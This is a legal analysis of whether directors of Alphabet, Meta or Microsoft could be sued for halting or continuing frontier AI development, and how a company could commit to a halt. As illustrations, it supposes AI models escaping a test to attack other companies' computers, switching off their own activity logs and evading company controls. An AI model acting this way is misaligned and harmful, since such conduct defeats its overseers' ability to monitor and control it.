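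In *Ayers*, Will called bad faith a "high hurdle". A shareholder must give detailed facts suggesting that the directors knew, or should be taken to have known, that their conduct was legally improper. Will saw no sign of bad faith, because Foley's fellow directors had taken advice from a pay consultant, talked him down from $60 million and sent the grant to a second committee. National Law Review notes that later plaintiffs may call this part of the opinion dicta, because the shareholder had already given up the point. But it follows older Delaware Supreme Court rulings.

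Suppose the minutes show that seven Alphabet directors voted for the halt and three against. The dissenters face no liability, so the fund needs evidence of bad faith by at least five of the seven. Minutes showing that the board feared lawsuits and a regulatory crackdown will help defeat the suit. A company can insist that any records it hands over count as part of the complaint, and a judge need not accept allegations plainly contradicted by those records. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025), the amendments favour companies with thorough and consistent board records.

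The minutes might instead record that the company's lawyers had explained the duty to shareholders, and that the seven voted to stop for humanity's sake, expecting no benefit to Alphabet. The fund would then have a document implicating all seven and showing that they knew of the duty. No shareholder has brought such a case in Delaware, but this one would have a good chance of surviving the motion to dismiss.

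An executive has less protection than a director. Since 2022 Delaware has let charters excuse certain senior officers too, but only from claims that shareholders bring directly. If Pichai ordered the halt himself after a grossly negligent review, Alphabet could recover damages from him for his conduct as chief executive, even if its charter excused directors. The fund would still have to show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue him. Pichai would be in greater danger if Page and Brin opposed the halt and replaced the directors. The new board could have Alphabet sue him without meeting any of the tests above, because the company would be bringing its own claim.

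### If the judge lets the case continue

Directors usually file two objections at once, as Foley's board did. The first is that the shareholder should have asked the board before suing. The second is that the complaint does not describe a breach of duty. In deciding the second, a judge accepts the alleged facts and asks only whether the shareholder could conceivably win. A complaint that survives the first objection will normally survive the second.

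The fund would then get the emails, and the directors would have to testify under oath. Alphabet could still try to end the suit under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a company to appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate a derivative suit and ask the judge to dismiss it. The company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably, and the judge may then decide independently whether the suit should continue. Alphabet might add two new directors to serve on the committee. If the committee concluded after months of interviews that the suit would cost the company more than it could recover, it would have a fair chance of stopping the suit.

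### What could a court award?

If the fund won at trial, it would ask for the profits that Alphabet never earned, less what Alphabet saved by not pursuing them:

damages = present value of lost profits − present value of the spending avoided

Present value is what a future sum is worth today, calculated with a yearly discount rate that reflects delay and risk. In this example, the halt saves Alphabet $50 billion a year for three years. Without the halt, frontier models would have earned a steady profit for the ten years after that.

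| Assumed yearly profit and discount rate | Lost profits today | Spending avoided today | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40bn, 10% | $184.7bn | $124.3bn | $60.3bn |
| $27bn, 10% | $124.6bn | $124.3bn | $0.3bn |
| $40bn, 15% | $132.0bn | $114.2bn | $17.8bn |

If the yearly profit is a third lower, the damages fall almost to zero. Raising the discount rate by five percentage points cuts them by 70 percent. Each side would hire economists, but none of them could point to a company that had already earned steady profits from frontier models for ten years. William Shlensky's estimate of the revenue from night baseball was simpler, and the court still found it inadequate.

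Uncertainty about lost profits would not always protect the directors. In *SIGA Technologies v. PharmAthene* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an award of $113 million for lost profits on a smallpox drug that was not on the market when SIGA broke its agreement with PharmAthene. The court reasoned that a party whose deliberate breach makes profits hard to estimate should bear some of the uncertainty. *SIGA* was a contract case, but a fund that had proved bad faith would cite it.

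The Court of Chancery has the power to order Alphabet to start training again, but it would have the same difficulty supervising the research as a court that gave Microsoft such an order. If the board's process had been defective, the judge would more plausibly declare the vote invalid. The directors could then meet again, read the reports they had not read before, and vote for the same halt.

### Who would pay?

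Alphabet's independent directors could not pay $60 billion between them, but Page and Brin might be able to. With the company worth $3 trillion, insiders' 6.9 percent of the shares would be worth about $207 billion, and most of those shares belong to the two founders. If the founders had voted for the halt in bad faith, a shareholder's lawyers would focus on them.

Section 145 of the Delaware statute lets a company pay its directors' legal bills during a derivative suit. It does not let the company repay them for a judgment or settlement, since Alphabet would then be handing back the money it had just recovered. Insurance fills much of that gap, because the same section lets a company buy cover for losses it could not reimburse itself. Policies typically exclude deliberate fraud, crime and illegal personal profit, but only after a final judgment, so insurers usually contribute to settlements.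 A director who stopped frontier work out of conscience would have committed no fraud and made no personal profit, so his insurer might have to pay even if a court found bad faith, though much would depend on the policy's wording.

Directors' insurance at large companies covers hundreds of millions of dollars, not tens of billions, so a shareholder's lawyers would probably settle for something near the limit, perhaps with a promise about how the board will make such decisions in future. Some settlements consist only of promises. According to Bloomberg Law's *Hertz Settlement Stymied by $5 Million Fee Award* (2026), Hertz offered governance changes to end a suit over billions of dollars of share buybacks. In June 2026 Chancellor McCormick thought the changes looked good overall but hesitated over the lawyers' $5 million fee.

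### Hertz, Groq and Intel

Hertz has also faced suits over a large bet on technology. In October 2021 it announced an order for 100,000 Tesla cars, and it later lost heavily on its electric fleet. *Hertz Brass Sued Over EV Write-Downs, Stock Buybacks* (Rutz, 2026) reported on 6 October that a shareholder had sued the former chief executive, Stephen Scherr, and other officers and directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The shareholder alleges that they concealed weak demand for electric rentals while pursuing a strategy that lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Another investor, Anand Roy, sued in a Florida federal court and also alleged that Hertz had overpaid for its own stock by about $127 million, according to Bloomberg Law. On 9 October, *Hertz Settles Investors' Derivative Suit Over EV Fleet Losses* (Briseño, 2026) reported that investors suing on Hertz's behalf had settled with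 the company and its executives. No court is known to have ruled on whether buying the cars was itself a breach of duty.

A suit over Groq, a designer of AI chips, is a closer parallel to a halt. Nvidia agreed to pay $17 billion to license Groq's technology and set aside $3 billion in its own stock for the engineers who joined it from Groq. Groq then stopped designing chips and began renting out computing power, much as Alphabet might give up frontier models and keep its cloud business. On 2 October 2026 two former engineers sued Groq's directors and officers in the Court of Chancery. According to National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq’s “It’s Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit*, they allege that the founder, Jonathan Ross, negotiated the deal while discussing his own job at Nvidia, and that the board signed without first holding a shareholder vote or an auction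 and cashed out small shareholders at too low a price.

The engineers want damages, the return of insiders' gains and possibly the reversal of the deal. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* reports that the engineers admit no Delaware decision directly answers their question, and that Groq calls the suit "meritless". The court had published no ruling on the suit by December 2026.

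In March 2026 an Intel investor sued the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over the sale of a tenth of the company to the US government. The suit seeks money for breaches of duty (Bloomberg Law, *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US*, 2026). It too is in the Court of Chancery and has no reported result so far.

Shareholders do sue over strategy, but those who sued over Hertz also alleged hidden facts, and those who sued over Groq also alleged private gains for insiders. A fund suing over an openly explained halt that enriched nobody could allege neither, so it would probably fare like the Avis investor who objected to share buybacks that had let a hedge fund gain control. In December 2025 a federal judge applying Delaware law dismissed that case because the investor had not shown that four outside directors had benefited, were likely to be liable or lacked independence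 (Bloomberg Law's *Avis Shareholder, Board Beat Investor's Stock Repurchase Suit* (2025)).

### Suing over what the company said

The business judgment rule does not cover securities-fraud suits, which challenge a company's statements rather than its board's decisions. An investor can sue without first asking the board to act, but must show that the company or its executives knowingly or recklessly misled the market about something important, and that the stock fell when the truth came out.

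Hertz's investors got further this way. In October 2025, Kyle Dudek, a federal judge in Florida, let them proceed on two sets of statements about demand for electric cars, Bloomberg Law reported. In May 2026, Hertz agreed to settle for $10 million (Bloomberg Law's *Hertz Reaches $10 Million Settlement in Investors’ EV Demand Row* (2026)). The judge will consider final approval on 29 January 2027 (Levine's *Hertz $10M EV Securities Settlement (HTZ)* (2026)). These cases can also take years. Nvidia investors won permission to sue as a class in March 2026 over statements about sales to cryptocurrency miners in 2017 and 2018 (Bloomberg Law's *NVIDIA Investors Gain Class Status in Crypto Mining Suit* (2026)).

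If Alphabet repeated its forecast of higher capital expenditure in 2027 while its board was close to voting for a halt, investors who bought stock between the forecast and the halt would have an arguable case. Alphabet would reply that federal law protects forecasts that carry adequate warnings. It could also cite *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not support this kind of fraud claim, although a half-truth can. The directors could therefore debate a halt in private for months, provided nobody told investors during that time that the plans were unchanged.

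The pension fund would probably get nothing from such a suit because it bought its shares years earlier. The suit also could not bring back the models.

### Votes and sales

A shareholder who wants the work restarted might put a proposal to the annual meeting. These proposals are usually only advisory, and those on AI have mostly asked for more caution. At Microsoft's December 2023 meeting, 21 percent of the votes backed a request for a report on AI and misinformation. Goldman (2024) noted in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* that similar proposals at the two companies had little chance because the founders held so much of the vote. A proposal to restart the work at Alphabet, or an attempt to replace its directors, would also need at least one founder's support.

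Outside shareholders can sell their shares. If enough of them sold to push the stock down 10%, Alphabet's insiders would lose about $21 billion, and employees paid partly in shares would earn less. That would give engineers who want to build frontier models a second reason, besides the halt itself, to leave for a rival. Alphabet's free cash flow is already negative, so nervous lenders would also be a problem, although the halt would save cash. Selling is more likely than any lawsuit to change the minds of Alphabet's or Meta's directors, because it starts within hours and requires no proof of bad faith. It might not sway a founder who is willing to lose the money.

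At Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, the sellers would have an ally in any activist fund that bought the cheaper stock and campaigned to restart the work. Such a campaign is probably a greater risk to the board than a court ruling.

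## Could directors be liable for carrying on instead?

Shareholders can also sue a board for continuing frontier work. Suppose an Alphabet model breaks out of a test and attacks other companies' computers, and Alphabet pays billions of dollars in fines and settlements. A pension fund could claim that the directors should have seen the danger and stopped. It would rely on the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up reporting on the company's central risks and to respond to warning signs. Few such suits have survived a motion to dismiss in Delaware, although several of those that did concerned unsafe products.

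### From Caremark to Marchand

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million in fines and repayments for paying doctors to refer patients. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen held that directors who had not known of such misconduct could be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes his remark that this is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on.

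The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit over a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Under that decision, a shareholder can win by showing either that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

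The court also held that this kind of neglect breaches the duty of loyalty, because a director who knowingly ignores her duty is not acting in good faith. An exculpation clause therefore does not protect her, though it would if she had tried to oversee the company and done it badly.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier to sue directors for having no system to monitor a major risk. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, even though the shareholder had not shown that the directors ignored a specific warning. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and its business depended on the ice cream being safe to eat, so the board itself had to make a good-faith effort to monitor that risk.

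A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. According to Meson, a corporate lawyer at an investment bank, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular reports on it and did not act after the first crash. The settlement required a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and a long list of reforms. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe the same duty within their own areas, so a company's head of AI research could also be sued.

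### Boeing's missing bolts

In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to replace faulty rivets, but had not put the bolts back or recorded removing them. Regulators grounded 171 aircraft and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month.

Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. Using records obtained under section 220, they filled 95 pages with reports that the board and its committees had received over three years about inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, debris left inside aircraft, poor records and alleged retaliation against inspectors. The funds called nearly every report a red flag, meaning a warning that required the board to act. They also claimed that the board had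 approved production schedules that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance for the court to expand liability for boards whose companies fail again after promising reform.

Zurn (2026), who had by then joined the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed the whole suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August. The reforms that followed the crashes counted heavily in the directors' favour. Boeing now had a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, which met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. In October 2023 it authorised a $100 million investment in the struggling supplier, and the safety committee met within a day of the accident. Zurn wrote that the funds' theory risked turning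 thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

She rejected the alleged red flags. Many, such as the difficulty of hiring after the pandemic, concerned business risks, not breaches of law. Others were too vague. The directors knew that the aviation regulator had taken action against Boeing, but the complaint did not allege they knew that any of it concerned records of removed parts. Still others, such as debris and poor control of tools, had not contributed to the accident. A red flag must show so clearly that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm that ignoring it amounts to consciously disregarding a duty. The harm that follows must also resemble what the warning was about.

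Zurn's finding about workers who certified steps they had not properly completed is the most discouraging part for a shareholder. Management told the directors in 2023 that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn still found no sign of bad faith, because management was investigating the causes, retraining staff and reporting back. Directors of an AI company who heard every quarter that models were still evading the company's controls, and that engineers were still working on the problem, could make the same defence.

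### Business risk and legal obligation

These findings rest on a distinction between business risk and legal duty. Directors may decide how much business risk a company takes, but they may not decide that it will break the law. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." She also cited a 2022 decision in which the judge noted that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, but could imagine an extreme case where one might.

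On this view, the chance that a frontier model will do great harm is largely a business risk until a legislature or regulator makes it a legal one. If a board heard that a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, discussed the figure properly and continued, its decision would be difficult to distinguish legally from an aircraft maker's decision about how many planes to build each month. *Marchand* would still require the board to have some way of hearing about the danger.

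### Breaking the law for profit

Delaware law treats knowingly breaking the law for profit as a breach of the duty of loyalty. Lawyers now call this a *Massey* claim, after *In re Massey* (2011). Shareholders of Massey Energy, a coal company, alleged that its chief executive dominated the board, knowingly flouted mine safety law and put miners at risk to cut costs. The Court of Chancery found these claims plausible enough to take seriously. The funds suing Boeing tried to use *Massey* against the company's production schedules, but they did not claim that the schedules broke any law.

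In October 2026, the Court of Chancery considered how certain the illegality must be. The gene-sequencing machine maker Illumina had bought the cancer-testing company Grail despite a European Commission "standstill" order against closing the deal and a challenge from US regulators. The Commission fined Illumina about €432 million and forced it to sell Grail. Shareholders said that funding Grail and keeping it separate had cost another $3.09 billion. Pavers and Road Builders Benefit Funds' *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2024) alleged that the directors had justified the purchase by a "moral obligation" to save lives.

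Vice Chancellor Paul Fioravanti dismissed the case. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026), he reasoned that a company cannot violate a law that does not apply to it. The EU's highest court had since held that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the deal, and the Commission had withdrawn the fine. No US court order had barred the purchase. He also found no bad faith, because the directors had taken extensive legal advice and understood that the EU lacked jurisdiction. He called their choice a business judgment "in the face of uncertain regulatory risk".

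According to A&O Shearman, the ruling did not depend on whether saving lives was a good reason. The ruling also leaves open what would have happened if the European court had sided with the Commission. The directors might still have won, since Zurn wrote that the court will not infer bad faith in hindsight when a director honestly believed she was acting lawfully. An AI company's board could therefore continue if its lawyers sincerely thought a new rule did not apply. A board that continued because the fine was small, after its lawyers had told it the rule did apply, would be much closer to *Massey*.

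### What AI safety laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the catastrophic risks the law addresses include large-scale deaths or serious injuries, damage above $1 billion, help with building weapons, and a model escaping its developers' control.

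Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework each year explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. They must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. A company can also be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly Alphabet's revenue per minute.

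If Alphabet's board knowingly left a critical incident unreported to protect a product launch, it would be causing the company to break the law for profit, and *Massey* makes no exception for violations that carry small fines. The same reasoning would not apply to an accidental late report. A shareholder would also have to show that the violation had harmed Alphabet, which could be difficult if it had cost the company only $1 million.

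SB 53 does not require anyone to stop training. According to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

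SB 53 comes closest to requiring a halt when a company's own framework promises one. If Meta's framework said that it would pause training once a model showed a particular dangerous ability, and Meta kept training, it would violate the statute. Without that promise, the framework would create no duty to pause.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law take much the same approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Directors who deliberately ignored any of these duties could be acting in bad faith, but a company can meet them and continue its frontier work.

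The EU AI Act requires more than disclosure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce the risks they pose to the EU as a whole. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $15 billion for Alphabet at its current rate of revenue. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could stop sales in Europe but would not stop a training run in the United States. A board that defied such an order would need legal advice at least as good as the advice Illumina's board had.

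A court could also order a halt. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision, and the request is still undecided, according to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*. In October eight states sued OpenAI and asked for a ban on models that can improve themselves unless the company can guarantee that they respect human values. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which began the advocacy groups' suit in California, names Google and Meta among its defendants but not Microsoft. Until a judge grants one of these requests, the claims are only allegations, and a board may contest them while the work continues. Directors who knowingly disobeyed an injunction would have almost no defence.

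### Self-improving AI

Some lawyers think AI companies' directors are already exposed to liability. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues this about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems can change how they are built or trained with little human approval, and each change makes the next one easier. If nobody keeps a permanent record of the changes, managers cannot reconstruct what the system did and so cannot report it to the board. Companies leave out such records and approvals because they are expensive, which the post argues makes the failure deliberate and therefore closer to bad faith.

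The post also argues that *Marchand* should apply to large, diversified companies. Although Alphabet sells many products and Blue Bell sold only one, a fault in a system that maintains all of Alphabet's software would affect every product at once. SB 53 supports this view because it requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their oversight, even if they use the model only internally. Meson goes further and calls any company's decision to deploy or build AI "a Caremark event".

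That is probably too strong. No court has held that *Marchand* applies to self-improving AI, as the Stanford post concedes. Delaware's courts also dismissed an oversight suit against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to break into its customers' networks, because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. Under *Boeing*, a decision to spend less on monitoring looks like a choice about business risk unless a law requires the monitoring. The post's argument is strongest where directors had been told a particular design would make a system impossible to monitor and had approved it without asking for safeguards.

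A board with no reporting on the safety of its models would be exposed to liability under *Marchand*, if that case applied. Alphabet is an unlikely example because it has a Risk and Compliance Committee. The post suggests that a medium-sized logistics company whose scheduling software rewrites itself overnight might be a clearer test case than a famous AI laboratory.

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) observed on 14 May that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, and none is known to have done so by December. The first relevant ruling may come from California, in *Rosen v. Pichai*, the derivative suit over Alphabet's training data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), the complaint accuses 13 directors and officers of adopting "an unlawful business strategy".

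That allegation resembles *Massey* more than *Marchand*. Alphabet's directors will probably answer that courts are still working out when AI training infringes copyright, and that the board made a judgment about an uncertain legal risk, as Illumina's directors did. Because the allegation concerns copyright, a ruling for the directors would offer little guidance on whether a board may ignore evidence that a model is dangerous.

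### The same deference either way

Delaware courts presume good faith whether a board speeds up or slows down. In the Boeing case, Zurn treated both the production targets and the delays to them as business judgments. Chancellor Chandler, who decided the Craigslist case, applied similar reasoning in 2009 when he dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the market for risky mortgages. If the bank had given up those mortgages in 2005, shareholders could have complained of two years of lost profits, and the directors would have received the same deference.

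Oversight liability is a limited way to make AI companies careful. An oversight suit compensates the company, so harm to the public matters only when it becomes a cost to shareholders, which can take years. *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal* (Berg, 2026) reports that a shareholder sued Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders in November 2026 for allegedly putting profit ahead of young users' safety, after Meta had agreed to pay state enforcers $17 billion. The duty is weakest against the worst dangers, because if a catastrophe made the company worthless, shareholders would have little reason to sue its directors and little hope of recovering much.

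For a director thinking only of personal liability, though, a halt may be slightly safer. Shareholders have sued successfully after accidents, as in the $237.5 million Boeing settlement, but nobody is known to have won damages from a board for stopping dangerous work. Harm from a halt would also be harder to prove, because shareholders would have only estimates of lost profits, rather than victims, investigators' reports and a definite bill. This advantage would be small for directors who had kept good records, and smaller still at Microsoft if Washington courts turned out not to recognise oversight claims.

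### A reason to stop

The duty of oversight helps a board that wants to halt AI work more than a shareholder who wants to force a halt. If directors halt work because of a warning and are accused of sacrificing the company for the public, they can reply that responding to warnings is part of their duty to the company. The business judgment rule covers their response to the warning, as it did in the Skechers case.

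Suppose a safety team tells Alphabet's board that a model in training has learned to switch off its own activity logs, and the general counsel advises that continuing would breach the framework Google published under SB 53. A pause would protect Alphabet from a fine, a possible accident and a later oversight suit, so the directors could justify it by the company's interests alone. If the legal advice were right, they could not properly choose to continue. If it were uncertain, the reasoning in *Illumina* would seem to protect them whichever way they decided, provided they had listened to the advice.

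Directors who halt the work need the same records that would protect a board that carried on. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, set up a way for warnings to reach directors, and record their response at the time. Minutes that describe a specific warning would also make it harder for a shareholder to claim that the directors had invented a business reason afterwards.

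The duty of oversight justifies some halts better than others. It requires a good-faith response, and tighter containment or a delayed release might be enough. A fault in one model is a good reason to pause that training run but a weak reason to give up frontier development for good. To justify giving it up, the directors might use the Stanford argument about systems that nobody can monitor. If management could not promise reliable reports on any model above a certain ability, the directors could say they had stopped the work because they had no way to oversee it. A shareholder would reply that better monitoring costs far less than leaving the business, so the board would want evidence that it had asked for better monitoring and learned that it did not exist.

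## Can a company commit in advance to stop?

A board that votes to halt frontier work can vote to resume it a month later, and the business judgment rule would protect the second vote as fully as the first. New directors could also resume the work, and the old board cannot prevent that by resolution. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), directors facing a takeover adopted a provision that would have barred a newly elected board from removing the company's rights plan for six months if removing it would help the bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court struck the provision down because section 141(a) gives every board full power to manage the company, and only the charter can take some of that power away.

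A company needs something more binding than a vote if it wants its promise to last after its directors are replaced or change their minds. The main options differ mostly in who could enforce them.

| Device | Who must approve it | Who could enforce it | How the company could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Management, with whatever board review the company chooses | California's attorney general | Publish a new version |
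| Charter clause | The board, then holders of a majority of all votes | Any shareholder | The same approvals, unless the clause demands more |
| Conversion to a public benefit corporation | The board, then holders of a majority of all votes | Shareholders with 2 percent of the stock or, at a listed company, $2 million of it | The same approvals |
| Contract with an outside evaluator or investor | The board | The other party | Both parties agree, or the company breaks it and faces a lawsuit |
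| Pact with rivals | Each company | Nobody, if it is illegal | Any company walks away |

### Published safety frameworks

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have one, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, these frameworks set thresholds at which a company "may" pause a model's release or further development until it has adequate safeguards.

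Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes a firmer promise about releases than about training. Google lists "critical capability levels", such as the ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Once a model reaches such a level, Google will release it to outsiders only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable. Further training depends only on how well the model is protected against theft and tampering. Google recommends a security level for each capability, but it may also continue training if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching what other companies apply to similar models. Google therefore promises at most to delay a release, not to halt training, and its security standard can fall if its rivals protect their models poorly.

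Meta goes further by making a conditional promise to pause a training run. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced in April, a model counts as a "critical" risk if continued development could itself contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if releasing the model would uniquely enable one and Meta could not reduce the danger. Meta says it will then continue development only if it has finished its risk assessments and has working safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". But the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide whether a model is critical, and either of them can approve its release.

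Meta has already softened the wording once. In the previous version, Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development". The new version replaces that with conditions for continuing. The two may be logically equivalent, because a company that cannot meet the conditions has to stop, but the old wording would be easier to enforce.

Neither company makes its promise to anyone in particular, and nobody paid for it, so nobody could sue for breach of contract. Google says it aims to tell the authorities about a model that poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and Meta lets employees report violations internally. The main outside enforcement comes from California's SB 53, but only the state's attorney general can seek its penalty for ignoring a framework. A company may also rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and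 its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The framework makes it awkward for Meta to continue quietly past its own threshold, but Meta could change the threshold first.

### A clause in the charter

James McRitchie lost his case against Meta partly because he asked a judge to rewrite directors' duties. Laster pointed out that McRitchie could have the duties he wanted if they were in the company's charter, because Delaware's corporation statute lets the people who design a company tailor directors' duties there. Laster's example was a company run for diversified investors, but the same freedom would presumably cover a charter that required directors to put public safety ahead of profit in specified circumstances.

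A charter can bind a company in at least two other ways. It can limit the company's business, for example by excluding the training of any model that fails a defined safety test. Under section 124 of the Delaware statute, a shareholder or the state's attorney general can ask a court to stop a company from exceeding its purposes. Section 141(a) also allows a charter to give the board's powers to other people, so Alphabet's charter could let an independent panel decide whether a training run continues. The panel would take on the board's duties along with its powers, so the charter would also have to say that the panel may put safety first. Otherwise its members would owe shareholders the same loyalty as the directors they replaced.

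A charter amendment needs the board's recommendation and then a majority of all the votes that shareholders could cast. Zuckerberg could supply that majority alone at Meta, and the founders could supply it together at Alphabet. Outside shareholders would probably not get a separate vote. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a class of stock votes separately only if an amendment harms a power or right peculiar to that class. A clause that cost every share the same amount would not seem to qualify. Outside shareholders could still sue, and a founder who forced the amendment through would have to justify it as Edward Lampert justified his bylaws at Sears Hometown.

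A founder who can pass the clause alone can also repeal it alone, unless he gives up that power. Delaware lets a charter require more than a majority vote for particular decisions, and a company can then remove the requirement only by the same larger vote. If Zuckerberg, who holds about 61 percent of the votes, adopted a clause that needed 80 percent to repeal, he could not restart the work without the support of outside shareholders. This is the closest Meta can legally come to a binding promise.

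The clause would need careful drafting. A merger can replace a company's charter, and a Delaware company can convert into a Texas or Nevada one by a simple majority vote, so the clause would have to require an 80 percent vote for those steps too. It would also have to cover subsidiaries, since Alphabet could otherwise do the forbidden training in Google. Defining the trigger would be harder. A limit on computing power would be clear but might soon be out of date, while a phrase like "unacceptable risk" would leave the decision with whoever interprets it. Changing a bad definition would also take an 80 percent vote.

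Such a clause might also be bad for shareholders, because it would replace a future board's judgment with a guess made years earlier. They might accept it if it made customers or regulators trust the company more. If the clause lowered the stock's value and the founder had passed it to satisfy his conscience, it would face the same objections as a conscience-driven halt.

### Public benefit corporations

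Delaware also imposes different duties on directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names at least one public benefit, such as the safe development of AI. Section 365 requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

Directors satisfy their duties in striking that balance if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Failing to balance properly is not in itself disloyalty or bad faith, unless the charter says so or the director has a conflict of interest. This would greatly help a director who thinks stopping is right for the world but bad for Alphabet. If Alphabet were a public benefit corporation, she could vote to halt and record her real reason, as long as she had also weighed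 what shareholders would lose.

Section 365 protects directors whether they vote to halt or to continue, so converting to a public benefit corporation would make a halt safer for them without committing them to one. People threatened by a dangerous model could not sue, because directors owe them no duty under the section. Shareholders could sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. At a listed company they would need 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever was less, and many ordinary investment funds hold that much of Alphabet. But a fund that sued would more likely complain that the board had given safety too much weight than too little.

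Conversion has become much easier. Delaware originally required the approval of 90 percent of the stock, lowered that to two-thirds in 2015, and since 2020 has required only an ordinary charter amendment. Shareholders who object no longer get a special right to have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. The founders could therefore convert Alphabet or Meta, and later convert it back, by the same votes. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada company with a similar status and dropped it the following year. Microsoft would have to leave Washington to use section 365, or become one of that state's social purpose corporations. Because it has no controlling founder, it would need broad shareholder support either way.

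### Drift back towards profit

Anthropic organised itself as a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business took the same form in 2025. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that both will drift towards maximising profit anyway. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who applied it to listed companies. A bidder may offer a high price for a responsible company, planning to make it more profitable by behaving badly. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan, but sells because his own shares will not decide the outcome. Directors who foresee this pursue the same profits themselves before a bidder can, to keep their jobs.

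The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI start-ups weakened their shareholders when they should have guarded against "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold a large share of the company's future profits. The start-ups still depend on these groups. The chapter's main evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's controlling non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied money and computing power, and OpenAI's staff got him reinstated within days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without Microsoft and the staff.

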